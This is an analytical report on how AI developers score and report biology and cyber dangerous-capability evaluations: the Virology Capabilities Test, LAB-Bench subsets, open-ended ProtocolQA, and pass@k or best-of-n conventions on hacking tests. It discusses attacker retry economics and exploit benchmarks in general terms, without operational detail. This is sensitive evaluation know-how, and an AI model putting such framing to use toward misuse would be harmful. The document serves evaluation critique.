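In April 2026, SecureBio wrote that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint surpassed all other models it had tested on the VCT, but xAI had reportedly already given an older model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, 61%. That summer, SecureBio's top score rose to about 54% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while xAI again reported a higher score, listing 65.5% in its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5. A month later, xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 listed 67.4%. Anthropic's 56% for Mythos 5 was also above SecureBio's best result for Sol, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

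SecureBio's claim and xAI's scores do not strictly contradict each other, because SecureBio's record covers only the models that SecureBio has tested. The models it discusses by name in the April results come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If it never ran a Grok model, both organisations could be right. That would account for SecureBio's wording, but not for a gap of more than ten points. Several things could:

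- Grok may be better at virology. Its general standing gives little support to this, since Grok 4.6 trails Claude Opus 5 on five of the six coding tests in xAI's own card, but coding ability says little about virology.
- xAI may use another answer format. It labels three of its other biology tests as multiple-choice and one as open-ended, but gives no format for the VCT. A version with one correct option per question would be much easier than the exact-set version.
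- xAI may give partial credit. Full credit for each correctly judged statement is unlikely, because on the six-statement calculation above, a model that gets 52% of the sets exactly right would then score about 90%. A stricter form of partial credit could still produce a score in the sixties.
- xAI may use a subset of the questions. A model that scores 52% on the whole test would score 65.5% on the text-only questions if it managed about 46% on those with images. However, xAI describes the problems as multimodal, which suggests that it includes images.
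- xAI may give the model more help. It states the reasoning effort but not the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts. SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, but a strong model might make better use of a search tool than they did.
- Some questions may have entered Grok's training data. OpenAI described its copy as held out in several cards, while xAI's cards do not address the point. Restricted access makes a leak less likely but cannot exclude one.

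Refusals did not lower SecureBio's April score for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, because the checkpoint refused nothing. The 13.5-point gap between that checkpoint and Grok 4.5 is also unlikely to be due to chance if both answered all 322 questions.

Scores on open-ended ProtocolQA, another test that xAI and OpenAI both run, suggest that their methods differ. xAI reports 87.0% for Grok 4.5, twice the 43.5% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap this large between two leading models is hard to attribute to ability alone, and a similar difference in method may be inflating xAI's VCT scores relative to the others. The most plausible differences are in the answer format and the marking rule. xAI could settle much of this by publishing the number of questions and how it marks them, and SecureBio could settle more by testing a Grok model itself.

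Until then, the Grok scores are best compared with each other. The rise from 65.5% to 67.4% is small, and xAI calls it an "uptick". These scores are separate from Grok 4.6's 47.8% on xAI's "Biosecurity VCT", an internal companion test that mixes questions the model should answer with questions it should refuse.

### Whether beating the experts still means anything

The first model to outperform the median virologist on the VCT was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. By May 2026, even GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI deploys at low reasoning effort, exceeded the expert average of 22.1%. In July, all three GPT-5.6 models passed the stricter 31% mark, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. A score above the expert average therefore provides almost no new information about a new model from a leading company. Anthropic still used 22.1% as its threshold for "notable" capability that month,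 although the lowest score it listed was twice as high.

The baseline could still be useful for small or open-weight models, where a score below it would be mildly reassuring and a higher score would be a reason to test further.

Companies also draw different conclusions from high scores. OpenAI counts a result above 31% as evidence for treating a model as High capability. xAI published the highest score, 67.4%, and concluded that Grok 4.6 falls below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, with "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Even if xAI runs an easier version of the test, readers cannot tell what score would have changed its conclusion, because it gives no numerical threshold alongside the VCT result.

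The VCT remains more useful than the baseline because it still separates stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic's models from the summer of 2026 scored between 45% and 59%. In July, OpenAI suggested that two of its biology tests might be saturated, but its comments on individual results were about its tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, not the virology questions.

How much higher scores can go is uncertain, because some answers in the test's key may be wrong. SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models consistently gave answers that differed from the experts' key. If the models are right about any of these, a model could get a perfect score only by repeating the experts' mistakes. This matters more as models improve, because no virologist in the baseline group scores high enough to check the best models' answers.

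In SecureBio's view, the VCT results show that AI systems can give troubleshooting advice that normally takes years of training to provide. SecureBio says that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se", but that this ability applies to harmful work as much as to beneficial work. It therefore recommends that public models withhold expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, while legitimate researchers keep access.

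SecureBio partly accepts the objection that a novice would not know enough to ask such detailed questions, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to need expert help. The VCT covers the problems on which its contributors thought people would most likely fail without that help. This makes the test relevant to novices, but it does not show that a novice could describe the problem accurately, recognise good advice or follow it in the lab.

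SecureBio also asked some participants whether a model that matched their performance on such problems would make them more productive in the lab. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model for their work at the time. SecureBio said it and other groups would run follow-up studies of whether AI assistance improves the results of real experiments.

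## LAB-Bench subsets and question formats in biology reporting

LAB-Bench covers more everyday lab work than the VCT. Developers have used different parts of it, so a LAB-Bench score can be based mostly on questions about DNA sequences in one system card and entirely on questions about faulty lab protocols in another. Developers also ask some of the questions in two formats. On the open-ended version of one subset, results published in 2026 range from below 42% to 87%, a much wider spread than on the VCT.

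### The eight subsets

FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in July 2024 as part of its effort to automate scientific research. It published about 80% of the benchmark's 2,457 questions and kept the rest private to detect contamination. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones in training.

Inspect Evals lists the public questions by subset:

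| Subset | Public questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Analyse and manipulate DNA and protein sequences |
| DbQA | 520 | Retrieve information from biological databases |
| TableQA | 244 | Read tables from papers |
| LitQA2 | 199 | Find and use results in the research literature |
| FigQA | 181 | Interpret figures from papers |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Work out what is wrong with a lab protocol |
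| SuppQA | 82 | Find information in papers' supplementary files |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | Solve multi-step problems in DNA cloning |

All the questions are multiple-choice, because FutureHouse did not think AI models could reliably mark free-text answers in most of the categories. One option is "Insufficient information", which lets a model decline to guess, so there are three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right, coverage is the share it attempts, and precision is the share of attempted questions it gets right. A model that declined 28 of the 108 ProtocolQA questions and answered 60 of the other 80 correctly would have an accuracy of 56%, a coverage of 74% and a precision of 75%.

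Precision can overstate the ability of a model that declines some questions. On Cloning Scenarios, FutureHouse found that some models scored above chance on precision by declining the harder questions and guessing on the easier ones, although they could not work out any of the answers. It recommended checking multiple-choice results by having people grade open-ended answers.

FutureHouse also gave the questions to people, who beat every model on every subset except on TableQA precision, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly exceeded them. The conditions favoured the people, who could use any tool except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools. Tools matter less for FigQA, TableQA and ProtocolQA, but most models did much worse than people on those too.

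The human baseline is least reliable for Cloning Scenarios. Participants often thought the questions took too much work to be worth answering, and FutureHouse warned that the resulting score might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. Later claims that models surpass humans on this subset depend on that score.

### Planted errors and cloning problems

A ProtocolQA question starts from a published lab protocol. The writer introduces a serious error, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. For example, a protocol for getting bacteria to take up DNA might call for 45 seconds at 42°C. The writer could change this to ten minutes, report that no colonies grew, and ask what to do differently. (This example is invented.)

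The multiple-choice version would list a shorter heating step among the options, so the model would only have to recognise it. In the open-ended version, the model has to find the faulty step and propose a correction, and a grader has to decide whether to accept a vague or partly correct answer.

Cloning Scenarios are questions about molecular cloning, in which a researcher inserts a piece of DNA into a carrier that bacteria can copy. The scenarios come from real projects, and FutureHouse expected each to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. It thought high accuracy would probably be enough to show that a model was useful to molecular biologists. But each question covers only a narrow part of its scenario, and a model can sometimes find the answer by eliminating unlikely options.

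### Which parts developers use

Anthropic's earlier cards reported ProtocolQA, SeqQA, FigQA and Cloning Scenarios. Google DeepMind used all of these except FigQA for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. OpenAI uses only ProtocolQA, but it includes rewritten versions of all 108 questions in the public subset.

xAI reports two results. One is for open-ended ProtocolQA, and the other is a single figure that xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) calls "LAB-Bench practical MCQ", where MCQ stands for multiple-choice questions.

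| Developer | Subsets | Format | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ProtocolQA, SeqQA, FigQA, Cloning Scenarios | Multiple-choice | In the November 2025 card; gone from biology tests by September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | ProtocolQA, SeqQA, Cloning Scenarios | Multiple-choice | Used in 2025 |
| OpenAI | ProtocolQA | Open-ended | Still in use in October 2026 |
| xAI | Protocol, sequence and cloning questions in one figure | Multiple-choice | Still in use in August 2026 |
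| xAI | ProtocolQA | Open-ended | Still in use in August 2026 |

Saturation is a likely reason Anthropic stopped. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) cites the Claude Opus 4.5 card among several sources showing near-maximum or better-than-human results on parts of LAB-Bench. The open-ended version has lasted longer at OpenAI, whose models still score below its expert threshold.

### How subset weights can reverse a ranking

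xAI describes its practical questions as covering "protocol, sequence, and cloning reasoning". This suggests ProtocolQA, SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios, which have 741 public questions between them. However, xAI gives neither the number of questions nor the way it combines the subsets.

A developer can combine the three subsets by pooling all the questions and reporting the share answered correctly, in which case SeqQA counts for 81% of the score and Cloning Scenarios for 4%. It can also score each subset separately and average the three scores, so that each subset counts for a third.

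The choice can change which model comes first. In this invented example, Model A is better with sequences and Model B is better at the other two tasks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA (600 questions) | 540 correct (90.0%) | 480 correct (80.0%) |
| ProtocolQA (108) | 54 correct (50.0%) | 81 correct (75.0%) |
| Cloning Scenarios (33) | 11 correct (33.3%) | 22 correct (66.7%) |
| All questions pooled | 81.6% | 78.7% |
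| Average of the three subsets | 57.8% | 73.9% |

Model A leads by three points when the questions are pooled, and Model B leads by 16 when the subsets count equally. Both methods are valid. Pooling gives a more stable score because it relies on more questions, but it weights each skill by the size of its subset. FutureHouse did not choose those sizes to reflect each skill's importance for biological risk.

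The same uncertainty affects xAI's own results. Its practical figure rose from 71.1% for Grok 4.5 to 80.7% for Grok 4.6. If xAI pooled the 741 questions, Grok 4.6 got about 71 more right. A 12-point improvement on SeqQA alone would account for that, and would be a broad improvement in handling sequences. If xAI averaged the three subsets' scores, the rise could come from just nine or ten more correct answers on Cloning Scenarios.

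Tool use adds to the uncertainty about whether scores can be compared. FutureHouse expected tools to raise scores substantially on SeqQA, where software can do much of the analysis. xAI states that Grok had tools for BixBench, another biology test, but does not mention them for its LAB-Bench questions.

### Why xAI's open-ended scores are twice OpenAI's

Grok's multiple-choice score rose, but its score on open-ended ProtocolQA fell from 87.0% to 79.6%. Most of the multiple-choice questions may be about sequences, so a model could improve on them while getting worse at finding errors in protocols. Some of the fall could also be chance, since it is only eight questions if xAI used a set of 108.

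xAI does not state that it used 108 questions, but the scores suggest it. On a set of that size, 94 correct answers give 87.0% and 86 give 79.6%. Only about one in nine percentages with one decimal place matches a whole number of answers out of 108, so two matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Half the set would also fit, with 47 and 43 correct out of 54. The most likely explanation is that xAI ran the whole public subset once for each model.

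xAI revised the Grok 4.6 card five days after publishing it and listed "LAB" among the corrected results. This probably refers to the Legal Agent Benchmark, for which the card uses the same abbreviation, and not to LAB-Bench.

The available scores for open-ended ProtocolQA are as follows.

| Tested by | Model or group | Published | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 PhD scientists | Baseline | Median 42%; threshold 54% |
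| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Below 42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Below 54% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 43.5% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 87.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 79.6% |

A reported score of 43.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex conflicts with OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which places every model below the experts' median of 42%. No whole number of correct answers out of 108 gives 43.8%, although an average over several runs could. OpenAI shows the exact scores only in a chart.

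OpenAI has also changed its description of the 54% threshold. In February and April it called the figure the "consensus expert baseline", but in July it described the figure as the performance of the 80th-percentile expert. These measures differ because a consensus baseline uses the most common expert answer to each question, whereas a percentile ranks individual experts. OpenAI does not explain the change, so it is unclear which description is right.

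GPT-5.6 Sol's 43.5% corresponds to 47 correct answers, half of Grok 4.5's 94. Refusals and differences in reasoning effort can largely be ruled out as causes. Refusals affected less than 4% of answers on this test in February, too few to explain a gap of more than 40 points. Reasoning effort should have favoured OpenAI, which runs its capability tests at the maximum setting, while xAI reports results at "high".

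The wording of the question is a more plausible cause. OpenAI asks how to fix the procedure, while xAI asks for the single most important mistake. xAI's question may be easier because a model can identify the faulty step without knowing the right temperature or quantity. If xAI gives full marks for naming the step and OpenAI requires a specific correction, an answer that only names the step could pass xAI's test and fail OpenAI's.

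Graders can also differ in how they treat long answers. A model that lists five possible problems will often include the right one, and a lenient grader may accept the list. OpenAI had a related problem with HealthBench, the medical test, because longer answers had more chances to meet the marking criteria. It now deducts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Neither company has published its grader or full prompt for open-ended ProtocolQA, so outsiders cannot check how they treat long answers there.

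Web access could matter even more, because the original protocols are public and a model with a browser could look up the correct version and compare it with the one in the question. OpenAI ran GPT-5.3-Codex without browsing for this reason. xAI does not say whether Grok could search the web. If it could, its score may partly reflect an ability to find the original.

Together, these differences could plausibly explain most of the gap. OpenAI's 54% threshold also cannot be applied to Grok, because the scientists might have scored much higher under xAI's conditions. With only 108 questions, each company could easily mark its model's saved answers with the other's grader. This would separate the effect of the marking from that of the prompt, the tools and the model.

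### What LABBench2 changed

In May 2026, researchers at Edison Scientific, FutureHouse and the Broad Institute published LABBench2, a successor to LAB-Bench with 1,912 tasks. It covers similar skills in more realistic settings, and most of its questions have no answer options.

The original FigQA gave the model a picture of the relevant figure. The new version has three modes, in which the model receives the figure, receives the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself. The cloning tasks now require a complete procedure, including the DNA and enzymes, and software simulates the procedure to check whether it would work. New tasks cover patents, clinical trials and experts' reasons for excluding a study from a review.

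ProtocolQA2, the successor to ProtocolQA, has 125 questions based on longer protocols, some of them unpublished. In some cases, the model has to find the error in a document such as a PDF. Models are instructed to name only one important error, because they otherwise tend to suggest several changes. A model that follows this instruction can't get credit by listing many possible errors.

Laurent and colleagues found that, on the kinds of task both benchmarks include, accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and task. They attribute the drop to the open-ended answers and more realistic settings. Models were particularly weak at finding information. On the leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, the best score for interpreting figures is 66% when the model receives the image and 43% when it has to find the paper. The best score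 for cloning is 36%. Clinical trials and patents are already close to saturation, with top scores of 93% and 91%. The leading models there are older than GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

ProtocolQA2 results may also help explain the gap between xAI's and OpenAI's scores. The best listed score on ProtocolQA2 is 61.6%, from a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 43.5% on OpenAI's version of the older questions, even though ProtocolQA2 was designed to be harder. Differences in tools or in the models themselves might account for this, but it suggests that OpenAI's marking may be unusually strict. If so, lenient marking by xAI would explain only part of the gap between the two companies' scores.

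The leaderboard has the same weighting problem as xAI's practical figure. Edison Scientific averages 15 sub-benchmarks equally, so the 14 basic cloning tasks count as much as the 400 sequence tasks. Figures and tables account for six of the 15 scores because each is tested in three modes that are scored separately. Edison Scientific publishes the separate scores, so readers can apply other weights. It leaves out models that completed fewer than 14 of the 15 parts because it says comparing them would be misleading.

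Even one missing part can matter. GPT-5.2 with tools has the highest average, 0.609 over 14 parts, but a score of 0.2 on the missing part would lower it to 0.58, about level with the current second place.

The developers that still report LAB-Bench have been slow to adopt its successor, LABBench2. OpenAI's cards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and xAI's cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 all came out after the LABBench2 paper but use the original benchmark. OpenAI would need a new expert baseline if it switched, because its 19 scientists answered the old questions.

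### Whether research tasks can measure misuse

xAI partly accepts the objection in Epoch AI's review that LAB-Bench was built to measure help for scientists, not for attackers. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) calls ProtocolQA and BixBench "non-malicious capability indicators and review triggers" and says that strong results show broad scientific competence. Yet the same card introduces its whole group of biology tests, including these two, as safety-threshold evaluations.

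SecureBio argues for the VCT on the grounds that troubleshooting skills are as useful for harmful work as for legitimate work, and the same argument applies to tests that use harmless protocols. OpenAI hypothesises that learning to work in a lab, and especially to troubleshoot, is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. If so, a test on harmless protocols can measure a relevant skill without putting dangerous information in the questions.

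This argument is much stronger for open-ended ProtocolQA than for reading tables or searching databases, which are less related to the obstacle OpenAI describes. Even for ProtocolQA, the argument depends on whether skill at fixing well-known published protocols predicts skill at fixing unfamiliar ones. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench partly because of this doubt. Its 156 questions use procedures that scientists have carried out themselves and that are not available online.

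GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, well above the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4%, but its 43.5% on ProtocolQA fell short of the 54% threshold. The unfamiliar procedures in TroubleshootingBench were apparently harder for the experts but not for Sol. The comparison is rough because different scientists took the two tests, and only 12 took TroubleshootingBench. Still, the two results, read separately, would lead to opposite conclusions about whether Sol had reached expert level at troubleshooting. OpenAI treated Sol as High capability in biology because it exceeded the thresholds on the other three tests.

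## Attempts counted by pass@1, pass@k and best-of-n

The biology scores in the last two sections mostly measure how often a single answer is right, but developers often run each hacking task several times. They do this because a model's output is partly random, so it may break into a server on one attempt and fail on the next. Developers combine the results into one score in different ways.

### Five ways to count

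Suppose the correct answer to a puzzle is 12, and a model answers 12, 15, 12, 12 and 9 in five attempts. Its score depends on the convention for counting attempts.

| Convention | What it measures | Score on this puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Expected success of a single attempt | 60% |
| pass@k, here with k = 5 | Whether at least one of k attempts succeeds | 100% |
| Best-of-n, here with n = 5 | Success of the one attempt that a selection rule picks | 100% or 0%, depending on the rule |
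| Majority vote | Success of the most common answer | 100% |
| Solved in every attempt | Whether all five attempts succeed | 0% |

A best-of-n score depends on how the attempt is selected. On tasks with a right or wrong result, a grader with the answer key will always pick a correct attempt if there is one, so best-of-n equals pass@n. If the model instead picks the answer it rates most likely, it may pick a wrong one even when another attempt is correct. On tasks with a numerical result, such as how fast a program runs, best-of-n is usually the highest result among the n attempts.

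Majority vote works only when answers can match exactly, as on a multiple-choice test. Two working pieces of attack code rarely look the same.

Pass@k has the opposite limitation, because it rewards guessing. Random guessing on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right on one try and a 97% chance of being right at least once in 12 tries. The measure therefore suits tasks on which a lucky guess is nearly impossible, such as retrieving a long hidden string from a server.

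### Estimating pass@k

The standard way to measure pass@k is to run n attempts at each task, where n is larger than k, and count the successes. The tester then calculates the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n would include at least one success. A tester could also measure pass@12, for example, by running only 12 attempts at each task and recording whether any succeeded, but the result would be noisier because each task would score either 0 or 1.

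There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) of those choices contain only failures. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average pass@k over all tasks. If one of 16 attempts at a task succeeds and k = 12, there are 1,820 ways to choose 12 attempts, and 455 of them contain only failures, so pass@12 is 1 − 455/1,820 = 0.75. This equals 12/16, the chance that a random choice of 12 attempts includes the successful one.

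The formula is right on average because it averages over every group of k attempts, and each group is a fair sample. Treating the observed success rate of 1/16 as the true rate and calculating 1 − (15/16)¹² gives 0.54. This method underestimates pass@k on average.

The same 16 attempts produce very different scores at k = 1 and k = 12:

| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
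| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 75% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% |

A model that solved each task in only two of 16 attempts would score 95% at pass@12, so a model can score near the maximum without being reliable. Pass@12 is also sensitive to luck on hard tasks, since a single success in 16 attempts raises a task's score from 0% to 75%.

A similar formula, C(c, k)/C(n, k), estimates the chance that all of k attempts succeed. For a model that succeeds in 15 of 16 attempts, the estimated chance that 12 attempts all succeed is 25%. The single failure lowers the score from 100% by 75 percentage points, as much as a single success in 16 attempts raises pass@12 from zero.

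### Why one score cannot be converted into another

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k and best-of-n scores. For example, Model A might have a 50% chance of solving each task, while Model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 93.8% | 50% |
| pass@12 | 99.98% | 50% |
| Solved in all 4 attempts | 6.3% | 50% |

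Extra attempts help Model A a great deal and Model B not at all. Without other information, a pass@1 of 50% shows only that pass@12 is between 50% and 99.98%, and a pass@12 of 90% shows only that pass@1 is between about 17% and 90%.

Real models fall between the two extremes. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how software behaves without seeing its source code. According to noze's launch article, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solves 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have taken it to 96%, so it evidently solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. GPT-6 Astra rises from 88.0% to 99.2%, which means the extra attempts remove nearly all of its failures but less than a third of Sol's.

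The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern when it tested GPT-5.5 on its expert-level hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% at pass@1 and 90.5% at pass@5. The older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and 71.4%. Comparing GPT-5.5's pass@1 with GPT-5.4's pass@5 would make the older model look better.

GPT-5.5 also ranked differently under the two conventions, with the highest pass@5 of any model AISI had tested but the second-highest pass@1. AISI considered the model's lead within the margin of error, so neither ranking is firm, but a company that wanted to announce a record could have chosen to report pass@5.

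### Conventions in recent cards

In the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI counted attempts differently for each of three kinds of cyber test. For capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden string to retrieve, it ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. For CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications through real flaws, it ran three attempts and reported pass@1. For cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, it ran 16 attempts and counted a range as passed if any attempt succeeded.

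The rule for cyber ranges amounts to pass@16, which doesn't show how often the model succeeds. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a range will pass it 97% of the time, so it will usually get the same mark as a model that never fails. Even a model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of passing.

GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of OpenAI's 15 ranges, GPT-5.4 passed 11 and GPT-5.5 passed 14. The apparent drop from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 comes from a single range, on getting past a firewall, which GPT-5.4 failed and the other two models passed. If all three models have low success rates on that range, chance alone could produce this pattern.

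AISI instead gives the number of successes. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, as OpenAI reports in the July card. Both models would have passed under OpenAI's rule for its own ranges.

Irregular reports both how many challenges a model solves at least once and its average success rate. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, GPT-5.4 solved five of 11 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved seven, while the average success rate almost tripled, from 9% to 26%.

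The two measures can also move in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 "atomic" challenges, each of which tests a single skill, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22. But Astra had a higher average success rate in two of the three skill categories, with 100% in both, compared with 91% and 98% for Sol. In the third category, evading detection, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 56%.

OpenAI changed its tests twice after April. In July, it replaced its capture-the-flag challenges with 63 harder ones, on which Sol scored 96.7%. OpenAI's description of the new set does not include the number of attempts. The score is probably an average over repeated attempts, because no whole number of challenges out of 63 gives 96.7% (61 would be 96.8%). By September, OpenAI had retired both this test and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them.

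The table shows how varied the conventions are, even within one company's cards.

| Tester and card | Test | How attempts count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Capture the flag | pass@12 from 16 attempts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | CVE-Bench | pass@1 over 3 attempts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Cyber ranges | Passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Capture the flag, new set | Not given in the description |
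| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Protein binding prediction | pass@4 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | DNA sequence design | pass@1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench | pass@1 and pass@4 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench | Steps pooled over 5 attempts |
| AISI, in the GPT-5.5 card | Expert hacking tasks | pass@1 and pass@5 |
| AISI, in the GPT-5.6 card | Expert hacking tasks | Not stated |

The two AISI entries show why a missing k matters. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% or 90.5% on the expert tasks, depending on k. In July, OpenAI reported that AISI had scored the same model at 85.0% and Sol at 95.0%, but did not state k. The April scores all fit a set of 21 tasks and the July scores fit a set of 20, so the task set had probably changed slightly.

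The error ranges suggest that AISI averaged partial success rates, as pass@1 does. If it had marked each of 20 tasks as solved or unsolved, a score of 85.0% would have an error range of about ±16 points, but the card gives ±11.6. If it did average them, GPT-5.5's pass@1 rose by 18 points in three months without a new model, so the tasks, the snapshot or the test settings must have changed.

On ExploitBench, OpenAI goes further than pass@k by pooling the steps that a model demonstrates across its five attempts at each flaw. If one attempt demonstrates steps 1 to 6 and another demonstrates steps 1 to 4 and 9 to 10, the model gets credit for eight steps, although each attempt completed only six. The pooled score is a fair measure of what the model can do across several sessions, but it can be higher than the score from any single session.

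### "The best set of rollouts"

OpenAI writes that it records pass@12 on its capture-the-flag challenges "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one attempt. The phrase could mean several things:

- OpenAI may have used the standard formula on all 16 attempts and described it loosely. One success in 16 would then be worth 0.75.
- It may have picked the best 12 of the 16 attempts at each challenge. One success would then be worth a full point, because the best 12 always include it. That would turn pass@12 into pass@16.
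- It may have run several sets of 16, for example with different prompts or settings, and reported the set with the highest score.

For a strong model, the standard formula and the best 12 attempts give similar scores. If a model solves 80 of 100 challenges in most attempts, eight exactly once and 12 never, the standard formula gives 86% and the best 12 attempts give 88%. The gap is at most a quarter of the share of challenges solved only once, plus a twentieth of the share solved twice and a much smaller fraction of the share solved three or four times. Choosing among whole sets could raise the score by more, since some settings may suit the model much better than others.

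OpenAI's September description of SRE-Bench is similarly ambiguous, but the scores show that it must have used ordinary pass@4, counting a task as solved if any of the four attempts at it succeeded. The description says that for pass@4 OpenAI reports "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", which literally means the best of four complete runs through the benchmark. Accuracy varies little between complete runs on 262 tasks, so with an average of 88%, the best of four would be about 90%, far below the published 99.2%.

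### The highest score across snapshots

Developers also take maxima over versions of a model, as Anthropic did when it reported Claude Opus 5's best biology scores across several snapshots.

Taking the highest of several noisy scores raises the result even if the snapshots are equally good. Suppose two snapshots both have a true score of 50%, and each is equally likely to get 48% or 52%. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one snapshot gets 52%, and in the fourth both get 48%. The higher score is therefore 51% on average, one point above the true score.

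The bias from reporting the highest score among several snapshots grows with the number of snapshots and with the noise in their scores. If scores vary with a standard error of two points, the highest of four averages about two points too high, and the highest of ten about three. Only variation between runs matters here, because all the snapshots answer the same questions. If the questions happen to suit the model, every snapshot's score rises together.

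A gap of two or three points between two companies' scores can therefore be entirely due to one of them testing more snapshots. The highest scores on different tests may also come from different snapshots, in which case no single version of the model achieved all the results in the card.

The practice makes more sense as a safety check, since snapshots can differ in ability as well as in luck. The bias then adds caution by making the company more likely to treat the model as dangerous.

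OpenAI did something similar for two versions of Astra, and published both scores. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the standard version scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version 0.35, and OpenAI put the higher score in its table. On a test of predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45. Astra's predecessor, Sol, scored 0.43, so Astra did slightly worse or slightly better depending on the version. Neither Astra score came near OpenAI's warning level of 0.75, so the choice of version did not affect its conclusion.

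Selection can also bias scores downwards. OpenAI chose its 63 new capture-the-flag challenges partly because GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved them. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, and others reflect weaknesses particular to that model. Comparing GPT-5.3-Codex with later models on this set would therefore exaggerate progress.

### What counts as one attempt

All these conventions count attempts equally, although attempts differ greatly in size. In April, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for each attempt at its hacking tasks, and GPT-5.5's performance was still improving at that limit. During an attempt that long, a model can try an attack, see it fail and try another, so one long attempt may contain more tries than several short ones.

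A single attempt can also include parallel work. GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but runs additional computation in parallel. On the DNA design test, it scored 16.5% at pass@1, compared with 13.8% for the standard setting. Both scores are for a single attempt, but the Pro attempt used more computation. When OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser, one attempt could involve up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the problem.

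Comparing models at the same k is fair only if their attempts have similar limits on time, computing and feedback. METR has dealt with this on RE-Bench by fixing the total time and dividing it among attempts. The number of trials also differs between developers' Cybench scores.

### Matching the convention to the attacker

Pass@k is a suitable measure when an attacker can easily retry and recognise success. Someone developing a browser exploit can install the browser on a private computer and run the model's code there repeatedly. They can see whether the code takes control of the browser, and nobody else sees the failures. For this attacker, a model that succeeds once in 16 attempts may be almost as useful as one that always succeeds.

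When an attacker can keep retrying, cost matters more than reliability. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in ten, a working exploit costs $500 on average. The security company Irregular estimates this cost per success directly. On CyScenarioBench, it fell by a factor of 2.7 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while the average success rate rose by a similar factor.

Pass@1 better fits an attacker inside a company's live network, who may get only one try because a failed attack can trigger an alarm. OpenAI gives a similar reason for using pass@1 on CVE-Bench, noting that a consistent model may be able to evade systems that look for large-scale attack attempts.

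Most real attacks have several steps, and retries help more if the attacker can repeat each step separately. If an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes the whole sequence about 35% of the time. With a second try at each step, and independent results, it would succeed about 90% of the time. Pass@1 for the whole attack would therefore understate the danger if an attacker could save progress and retry.

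In biology, retries are less useful to a novice, who can easily ask a model the same question 12 times but may have no way to tell which answer is right before spending weeks in a laboratory. Majority vote fits this situation better because picking the most common answer takes no expertise. Pass@k is closer to the situation of a skilled team that can test several designs at once. OpenAI uses pass@4 for its protein-binding test, but it also argues that a low success rate at one step can hold back a whole biological project because experiments are expensive. Using pass@4 is consistent with that argument only if the team can afford to test four predictions.

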